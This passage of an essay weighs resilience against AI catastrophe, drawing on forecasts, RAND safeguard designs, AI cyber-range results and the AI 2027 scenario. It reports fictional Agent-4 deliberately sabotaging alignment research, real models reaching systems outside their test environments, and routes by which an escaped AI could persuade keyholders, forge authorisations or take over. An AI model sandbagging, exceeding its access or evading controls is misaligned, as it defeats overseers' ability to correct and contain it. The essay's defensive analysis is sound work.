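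The example also shows how effective prevention must be to match the full programme. With 10 total failures in the hundred, the programme avoids 19 per cent of the permanent losses. For the same money, alignment research or a ban would have to stop about 19 of the 100 catastrophes to do as well, assuming it stopped the same share of total failures as of other catastrophes. With 80 total failures, stopping two would be enough. Someone who thinks most catastrophes would be total should therefore switch to prevention even if its chance of success is small.

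The best use of money also depends on how much there is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect diminishing returns in each layer, because the first money goes to the cheapest improvements. After that, another layer offers equally good value. They conclude that funding all three layers tends to be best only when the total budget is relatively large. A small charity may do better to fund a single layer, while a foundation planning to spend billions has more reason to divide its money. This reasoning assumes that each layer has a decent chance of stopping the threat, and critics of resilience deny that the last layer does.

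### Whether resilience breeds complacency

If resilience made AI developers more willing to take risks, c would rise while g and e fell. It would take less of this complacency to make the programme harmful overall if total failure were more likely. In the hopeful version of the example, a 23 per cent increase in catastrophes would cancel the programme's benefit. In the pessimistic version, an increase of less than 2 per cent would be enough.

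Developers have some incentive to behave this way, because other people would bear much of the harm. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts judged general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, and AI users and the public most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard.

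They did not measure whether better defences make developers more reckless. The experts also ranked competition between developers among the most severe risks. If competition already sets the pace of releases, confidence in society's defences may not change that pace much.

### How often forecasters expect a catastrophe to be total

All these calculations depend on what share of AI catastrophes would be total. The most direct evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting, mainly of geopolitical and economic events). They explained their forecasts in writing, debated them in teams and revised them.

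Rose Hadshar and the institute later published the results on AI. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, and the probability that it would cause extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates for the period to 2100, with the ratio between them added.

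| By 2100 | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 18% | 25% |

On these figures, between a fifth and a quarter of AI catastrophes on this scale would end in extinction. That share is similar to the one in the left-hand column of the invented example, where 10 of the 40 uncontained catastrophes are total. The ratio is rough because it divides the median answer to one question by the median answer to another. For the period to 2050, the superforecasters' ratio is only 4 per cent.

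The bigger problem is that extinction is only one kind of total failure. Some participants thought extinction unlikely because people in remote places would survive, but those survivors might have no say in how the world is run. The tournament's figures don't measure how likely that outcome is.

The Forecasting Research Institute's smaller follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, only partly filled the gap. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. This time the definition included collapse as well as extinction, but only if the world's population stayed below a million, or its annual output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years. A permanent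 AI takeover that left ten million powerless people in a rich economy would not count.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause severe harm, which included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. So they disagreed less about whether AI could do enormous damage than about whether it would do so this century. This matters for resilience because a slower danger would leave more time to build defences.

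### Takeovers that leave survivors

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in 2025 what would happen to people if misaligned AI systems had already seized effectively all power. He guessed that the expected death toll would be about half of all living people, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within 300 years. About 15 percentage points of the extinction risk come from industrial expansion that makes the Earth unlivable, and another 4 from AI systems whose goals include human deaths. Most of the rest comes from the takeover itself. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

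Every outcome he describes is a total failure, including the 75 per cent in which some people survive, because the survivors have permanently lost control. Counting only extinctions would therefore miss three-quarters of these failures.

This could change the meaning of the tournament figures. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the AI experts' 3 per cent for extinction would imply a 12 per cent chance of takeover, which equals their entire figure for AI catastrophe. The comparison mixes different people's guesses, and some takeovers might kill less than a tenth of humanity. Even so, the same forecasts can fit either a quarter of catastrophes being total or most of them being total.

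Greenblatt also gives two reasons why preparations could save lives even if an AI system eventually won. Earlier failed takeover attempts could kill many people, and measures that do not prevent an eventual takeover could still reduce those deaths. Weaker AI systems might also kill a larger fraction of people, because they would find it harder to secure their victory without doing so.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees with Greenblatt about the likelihood of intermediate death tolls. He gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny, powerless remnant, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of people. That leaves 8 per cent for everything in between. He argues that armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He also thinks that people would fight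 back if an AI system began killing billions, so it would either lose early or exterminate them to remove the threat.

Levin argues that human defences either defeat the attacker early or give way completely. If he is right, there are few partial failures in which resilience can limit the damage, and the breaking point of systems such as power grids and hospitals matters more. Strengthening these systems would be valuable mainly if it moved some cases from the worst outcome to the mildest.

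### Why the severity threshold matters

Forecasters consider smaller AI disasters far more likely than huge ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of its standing panel of more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The experts gave a 2 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2050.

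The forecasters most often expected the smaller events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Hardening directly addresses both, so it could be useful many times even if no AI system ever tries to take over. But the forecasters did not estimate extinction or permanent loss of control in this survey, so we can't tell from their answers what share of the worst cases would be total failures.

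The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave much higher probabilities for what they also called catastrophic harm. Assuming that organisations took no further precautions against AI, they put the chance of such harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks, and at 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities. These figures are higher partly because the study counted harm as catastrophic if it involved over a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, or over $100 billion in losses, which one very destructive hurricane can cause.

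The experts in the study put substantial weight on the middle of the severity scale as well as the top, which gives some support to planning for partial failures. But the top category includes both a million deaths and the end of humanity, so a critic and a defender of resilience could both accept every number in the study.

Another common survey question has the opposite problem, because it combines extinction and permanent disempowerment but leaves out partial failures. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers such a question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. This comes closest to an estimate of total failure as a whole, but without a matching figure for partial failures, there is no way to calculate what share of failures would be total.

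Individuals' estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, are even harder to use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent, and notes that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others mean permanent disempowerment. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of reducing many uncertainties to a made-up number. Even an accurate single number would not be enough to judge the value of resilience, which depends at least on the chance of partial failure and the chance of total failure.

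Some of the most prominent recent warnings are about loss of control rather than deaths. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A question defined by the number of deaths could miss such a loss of control.

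### How far to trust the numbers

No one can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the tournament organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave lower figures of 1.82 per cent for catastrophe and 0.088 per cent for extinction. But people who are good at guessing their colleagues' opinions may not be good at predicting the distant future. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

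Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters, even though both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. The wording of a question, by contrast, can greatly change the answers. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction risk, the median answer was 5 per cent with one phrasing and one in 15 million with another.

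Recent events give a reason to lean towards the higher figures. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and experts had underestimated it by less. In the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if AI could match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by then. But being wrong about the speed of AI progress doesn't show that someone is wrong about what share of catastrophes would be total, because faster progress could make both partial and total failure more likely.

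AI models now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026 the median probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, was 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The institute also asks the models for the probability of AI-enabled human disempowerment, which is more relevant to testing the total-failure argument.

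Each forecaster assumed some level of defences, usually without stating it, so none of these probabilities measures what resilience achieves. A low probability of extinction may even reflect confidence that people will prepare, and one argument in the tournament was that humans would defend themselves. A low figure therefore does not prove that preparation is unnecessary.

A funder would need to know how likely a permanent loss is if governments harden power grids and store food, and how likely it is if they don't. The institute has begun to ask AI models for forecasts under different policies. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts like these among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because only one of the two policies will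 happen.

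## Whether hardening can hold against a superintelligent attacker

Hardening would be most valuable if it turned some total failures into partial ones, but none of the forecasts measures whether it could. Two teams at RAND, an American research organisation, have treated this as an engineering problem, asking whether people could build defences based on limits that no attacker could overcome, however intelligent.

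### Limits that apply to any attacker

In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Moon propose a preliminary framework for finding limits that would constrain even a very capable AI system. Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on that work in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), looking for limits in computation, information and the physical world.

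No attacker, however intelligent, will ever find a 256-bit encryption key by trying every possible value. There are about 10⁷⁷ of them, and even the best general method for a quantum computer would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find the right one. At a trillion steps a second, that would take nearly a billion times the age of the universe. An attacker might, however, find a shortcut in the cipher's mathematics.

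Information limits are stricter. If an intercepted signal contains no information about a secret, an attacker can't extract the secret from it, however intelligent the attacker is. Physical limits also apply. Software can't turn a valve that has no motor, and a factory needs materials and energy whoever designs it.

Writers on AI disagree about how much such limits matter in practice. An essay on the investment firm Pebblebed's blog argues that computer science has no theory of intelligence, but that its concept of a "hard" problem can shed some light on what intelligence can't do. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that the theory of hard problems sets no practical bounds on AI, because most of its results concern fully general solutions to problems that grow without limit. A real attacker might need to solve only one problem of one size. This is a good objection to sweeping claims about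 what AI will never do, but it has less force against cryptography, because cryptographers deliberately choose problems whose typical cases seem hard and make a new case for every key.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties that no intelligence could fully remove grow until nobody can predict what the system will do. In a discussion of the essay, a reader objected that an AI system would simply choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

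That objection applies to every limit. An attacker that can't break a cipher will look for somebody who holds the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept this and build it into their design, in which good defences would close the routes that are certain to work and leave the attacker with ones that might fail or attract attention.

They describe how in the standard terms of security engineering. A primitive is a basic building block, such as a cipher. A protocol sets out how the blocks work together, and practices are the habits that keep the system usable for the people who run it. A threat model is an exact description of what the attacker can do. The threat model matters most in the argument about superintelligence, because assuming an attacker who can do anything rules out every defence before the analysis begins.

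### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the method with an example in which two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message that an AI system called AIvan tries to intercept. AIvan's assumed abilities grow in stages, from finding stored encryption keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders respond by adding layers of protection.

Alice and Bob first move the keys offline so that AIvan can't steal them over a network. They add Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that stops electronic equipment from leaking radio signals. They then switch to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

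An example shows why the one-time pad is different from the other layers. Suppose Alice needs to send Bob, who operates a valve, the order OPEN or SHUT. They have agreed in advance on the random key RCTJ. They number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, and Alice adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z, so OPEN becomes FRXW. Bob subtracts the key and reads OPEN.

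AIvan sees only FRXW. The key RCTJ would turn it into OPEN, the key NKDD would turn it into SHUT, and any other four letters would result from some other key. All 456,976 possible keys are equally likely, so FRXW gives AIvan no evidence about which order Alice sent, however intelligent he is. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s.

The proof covers only secrecy. If AIvan guessed correctly that the order was OPEN, it could change FRXW in transit so that Bob read SHUT, and Bob would need a separate check to notice the change. Alice and Bob also have to exchange the key safely beforehand, keep it hidden and never use it twice. In the 1940s the Soviet Union reused pages of its one-time pads, which let American codebreakers read thousands of its messages.

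| Defence | What it relies on | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Offline keys | Physical separation from networks | A person carries the key out or malware in |
| Faraday shielding | The physics of radio waves | A gap in the shield, or a person inside it |
| Post-quantum encryption | An unproved assumption that some problems are hard | A faster algorithm |
| One-time pad | A mathematical proof | Theft or reuse of the key, or poor randomness |

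Most rows of the table include a failure that needs a person's help, willing or careless. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore treat people as a separate route of attack. They argue that persuasion is never assured, and that an AI system relying on it would risk exposing itself. Defenders can make such an attack less likely to succeed by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret among several people.

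Suppose, for illustration, that AIvan has a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one keyholder, and an action needs three of them. If every keyholder decides independently, AIvan has a 2.7 per cent chance of succeeding at one site. If it can try a hundred such sites, it has about a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at one or more.

Detection lowers AIvan's chance of success, because each failed attempt leaves at least one person who refused and could report it. If half of the failures lead to an alarm that stops AIvan everywhere, its chance of succeeding first drops to about 5 per cent. If only one failure in twenty does, the chance is about 36 per cent. Encouraging people to report strange requests, and making sure somebody acts on the reports, may therefore be worth more than adding another keyholder.

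The calculation is too favorable to the defenders in one respect, because the three keyholders may not decide independently. A forged order from their director could fool all of them at once. A series of role-playing games provides a little evidence on persuasion. MIRI's Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, winning some games and losing others. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but nobody knows whether it could reliably persuade three people in a row.

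### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

Gruetzemacher applies the RAND idea to whole societies. He divides the "extremely costly" incidents, from which people could still regain control, by cause.

Some losses of control are accidental, such as a chain reaction among AI systems that act faster than people can supervise them. He recommends circuit breakers for these, which would cut connections automatically, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Other losses of control are adversarial, with an AI system deliberately resisting control. These call for increasingly severe measures, each approved at a higher level of government than the last.

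Adversarial incidents differ in how capable the AI system is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. Gruetzemacher identifies a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has just escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. After that, it may spread, acquire money and equipment, and prepare for countermeasures. Hardening that slowed its spread would lengthen this window.

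For the "impossible" incidents, he proposes a method with two steps:

1. List every scenario in which people could not regain control.
2. Change infrastructure or institutions so that regaining control in that scenario becomes "extremely costly" instead of "impossible".

In practice this means writing down the conditions people would need to regain control from an AI system that has already escaped. One of his examples is that robots and other autonomous machines should stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic authorisation from computers that people control. Each machine's hardware or firmware would enforce the rule, so that other software could not override it. An AI system that seized a million delivery robots would lose them when their authorisations expired, unless it could forge or steal new ones.

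His other example is that people should be able to shut down any large power plant or grid quickly by physical means that no cyberattack can bypass. Restarting it would require two people to prove their identities on site. But a switch that can black out a region is also a target for saboteurs, and for an AI system that benefits from a blackout.

Both examples concern things that many different takeover plans would need, so electricity and machines are plausible cases of the shared step in the earlier three-route example. MIRI's warning that nobody can list all the attacks a superintelligence might invent also matters less here, since an unforeseen attack might still need electricity.

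Gruetzemacher admits that these examples need much more technical detail. Compiling a complete list of conditions would take a large, ongoing effort involving many experts, and he doesn't know which organisation could run it. He warns governments not to design the defences with human attackers in mind, because protection adequate against criminals or foreign spies may fail against an advanced AI system. He also expects hardening to deter some takeover attempts, and would add controls on technologies with dangerous uses, such as equipment for engineering pathogens.

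### Weak points in the plan

Human attackers have already got past some of the safeguards in the AIvan example. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, reached the control systems of Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably through infected USB drives, although those systems had no internet connection. A Faraday cage doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a secret. If people can defeat these measures, a superintelligence presumably can too.

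Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim that good defences "deny, delay, and expose" an attacker, not that they can be perfect. Stuxnet gives this claim mixed support. An attack that has to wait for somebody to plug in a USB drive is slower and less certain than one over the internet. Researchers did find the malware, but by then it had damaged about a thousand centrifuges, and late detection is useful only if people still have the power to respond.

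Upgrades also take years. NIST, the US standards agency, asked cryptographers for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. The US government had set 2035 as the target for moving its own systems to these methods. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in months, a programme on that timetable would be far too late. Gruetzemacher would start with the easiest measures, but this helps only if they include the important ones.

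Hardening would have to cover most of the world. An AI system that needed robots or a laboratory could use those in whichever country had hardened them least, and Gruetzemacher concedes that many of his measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them widely. The system might not need to defeat everyone, because if it killed one per cent of humanity, about 80 million people, the rest might obey it out of fear. Preventing killing on that scale would mean securing weapons, water, food, chemical plants and vehicles almost everywhere.

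Hardening may not stop a superintelligence, but its breadth partly compensates for this. A hardened power grid or weapons store resists any attacker, including terrorists, hostile states and AI systems whose safeguards somebody has removed, whereas making one company's models safe does nothing about those other attackers.

New science is the hardest problem for hardening. A superintelligence might invent a weapon as far beyond present defences as the atomic bomb was beyond those of 1900. The AIvan example allows for new physics, and a message encrypted with a one-time pad would still be secret, because Shannon's proof doesn't depend on physics. But the proof covers only information, and nobody has a comparable proof that a power station or a human body can be protected.

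Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their position as a hypothesis that security engineers and AI researchers still have to formalise and test. No one can yet test it against a superintelligence, but results from late 2026 show how some of its components fare against the best current AI systems.

### Software with machine-checked proofs

Most software contains errors that attackers can exploit. Programmers look for them by running tests, but tests cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A 16-byte input can take 2¹²⁸ values, too many for anyone to try. Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that covers every input, and a simple program checks the proof line by line. The work used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

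Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how the company's Claude models proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared components that programmers use to build other software. Some of the libraries contained errors that had gone unnoticed for years, which Claude had to fix before it could complete the proofs. The proofs apply to the compiled code that a chip runs, so they would also catch mistakes in translating source code into machine instructions.

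This is good evidence for the defence. A valid proof rules out errors within its terms, so even a superintelligence would have none of those to exploit. The speed also weakens the objection that upgrades take years, at least for software. And people don't need to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, because they can check it with a program that involves no AI.

Each proof is narrow, though. A typical one shows that a test program built from the library, running one task at a time on a RISC-V chip, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The seL4 proof covered much more, including that the system did what its designers had specified, so comparing 123 libraries with one kernel by count alone would exaggerate the progress.

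*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses the same weakness in AI-written proofs generally. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of analysis. Their example is Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who asked a Claude model to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They think such runs are excellent for finding errors but don't establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model of the program and the specification that somebody wrote. As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part.

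Many attacks need no software error, so a proof that software has no memory errors would not stop them. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their intended test environments during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

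### The test on Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its designers also analysed the likely threats and put the network through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

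AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, and the median run cost $168.

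Three conditions made the task easier:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.
- No security team was watching the network.

The missing safeguards matter a good deal when judging what members of the public could do with these models, but very little when judging a rogue AI, which would not respect them. The setup error is more important here, because the runs don't show that the models could have won from the intended starting point. The runs also leave the RAND argument partly untested, because Vermeer and Heitzenrater rely on defenders noticing an attacker, and Zero Energy had no defenders. A real security team might have had about five hours to catch the fastest run.

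The evidence on the cost of an attack is clearer and favours the attacker. The defences were supposed to make a break-in expensive, but breaking in cost less than $200. However, this was only one network, and the models did not have to overcome any law of physics. They found openings that its careful designers didn't know they had left. Gruetzemacher's examples assume that systems secure today would also resist a superintelligence. Zero Energy gives reason to doubt that a design review can identify those systems.

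*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a different evaluator, Irregular, reports more resistance in tests where the models had to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| FrontierCyber challenges solved | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Some real systems therefore still withstood the attacks. But the zeros in the last row are only weak evidence that such systems would withstand a superintelligence, because the other rows changed so much from one model to the next. The difficulty labels are also rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

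Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less original. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had blamed the danger on old flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and that AI can now find in huge numbers (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said AI was also helping people fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, which runs most servers, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month.

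Fixes help only where somebody installs them, and installation is slowest in infrastructure with old equipment. NCSC's *Cyber chief* says that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in AI models changes the risk for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

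The RAND researchers' idea is closer to reducing exposure than to repairing flaws quickly. An organisation that relies on repairs has to keep finding flaws before the attacker does, and Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can. A pump with no network connection can't be attacked over a network even if its flaws go unrepaired, although a person could still carry malware to it.

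### New results on cryptography

Zero Energy tested how well people had built a system. In November 2026, AI found results that tested the mathematics such systems depend on.

The most widely used post-quantum methods rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position seems extremely hard in so many dimensions, even for a quantum computer. Practical systems use lattices with extra structure to save time and memory, and cryptographers have long worried that this structure might also help an attacker.

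On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found. One paper contains a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the papers' proofs passed machine checking.

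Quasi-polynomial time grows far more slowly than the exponential time that cryptographers hope an attack will need. As a rough illustration, for a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method that needs 2 to the power of the size takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, while a quasi-polynomial method that needs the size raised to the power of its base-2 logarithm takes 2¹⁰⁰. That is still an enormous number of steps, but an attack of that size is no longer out of the question, and later improvements could reduce the number. Running the attack would also require a large quantum computer.

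A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for key exchange and digital signatures, which both use structured lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods. NIST said on 3 December, in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), that it remained confident in its standards.

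A second set of discoveries, about cryptography now in use, is harder to judge because the laboratories have not published it. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that these findings had led US officials to urge a faster switch to post-quantum methods, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics or in how particular systems use it.

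New attacks on cryptography may not stay secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If one laboratory's model can find a new attack on lattice-based cryptography, a more capable AI that had escaped control might also find one, perhaps a better one, without anyone knowing.

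The published results don't refute the RAND argument, but they do rule out the reassuring reading that post-quantum encryption is as certain an obstacle as the one-time pad. Both appear among AIvan's obstacles, but only the pad's secrecy has been proved. The belief that lattice problems are hard is an informed guess by people who have tried and failed to solve them, and AI systems can now try too. Pebblebed's appeal to hard problems is sound for problems that really are hard, but it is difficult to know which ones are. The three papers that support lattice security show that AI can also strengthen the evidence for these guesses.

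Suppose that each of Gruetzemacher's robots checks a digital signature before accepting a new permit. An AI system that broke the signature method could issue its own permits and keep every robot running without persuading or bribing anyone. Designers could require two signatures that rely on unrelated mathematics, so that the attacker would have to break both. NIST has already standardised a signature method that uses no lattices, which could be paired with a lattice-based one. Designers would also want to be able to replace a method that failed, since robots might stay in service for decades. But any update channel that lets people change the check could let an AI system change it too. Fixing the check permanently in the hardware would remove that danger, but it would tie the robots to the methods their makers trusted when they built them.

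## Whether resilience buys time: the dispute over the AI 2027 scenario

Replacing ciphers, rewiring power stations and filtering the air in public buildings all take years, so their value depends on how long people would have before an AI system could take over. The best-known public argument about this is over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month account of how companies might build a superintelligence that ends up killing nearly everyone. Buterin replied that people would by then have much stronger defences than the story gives them, and several prominent writers on AI risk answered him.

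### What a scenario can show

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, guessing what would follow from each period until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends. After that, AI systems in the story speed up AI research, and the authors say their uncertainty grows substantially. They compare guessing the strategy of such systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

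A scenario like AI 2027 can show whether a chain of events is coherent and which assumptions its ending depends on. Buterin used it this way when he changed one assumption and asked what would follow. But a scenario can't show how likely its ending is. If it had twenty steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 12 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his scenarios are best guesses and that he isn't confident in every detail.

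The scenario's early chapters have held up fairly well. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was at 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had expected slower progress, wrote after a year that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. These checks concern the speed of AI progress and are not evidence about whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried.

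### The ending in which nearly everyone dies

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's AI system Agent-4 does much of the company's research and runs its cybersecurity. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. It holds back on the alignment research most likely to expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

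In AI 2027, researchers find that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to spoil the work. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario has two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on.

In the race ending, a later system called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. For about three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. The weapons silently infect almost everyone, and Consensus-1 then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the rest.

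By then Consensus-1 has already captured the political institutions, so people have lost control well before anyone dies. Better defences against disease could save many lives, but would not by themselves give people back control.

### Eighteen times less transmission

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that in the scenario the leading AI acquires vast powers while everyone else's defences barely change. Yet the scenario also has cancer and ageing cured by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

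Buterin gives rough estimates for three kinds of defence against airborne disease. Better air, through ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light, might cut transmission by a factor of 4. Telling people within hours that they are infected, so that they can isolate, might cut it by another factor of 3, and strengthening the immune defences of the airways might add a factor of 1.5. These multiply to 18. Buterin puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20, a reduction he says would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

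The reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Textbooks usually put it at 12 to 18 for measles in a population with no immunity, which is the right comparison for an engineered virus that nobody has been exposed to.

| Defences in place | Low estimate | Middle | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
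| None | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Cleaner air | 3 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Cleaner air and quick detection | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| All three | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |

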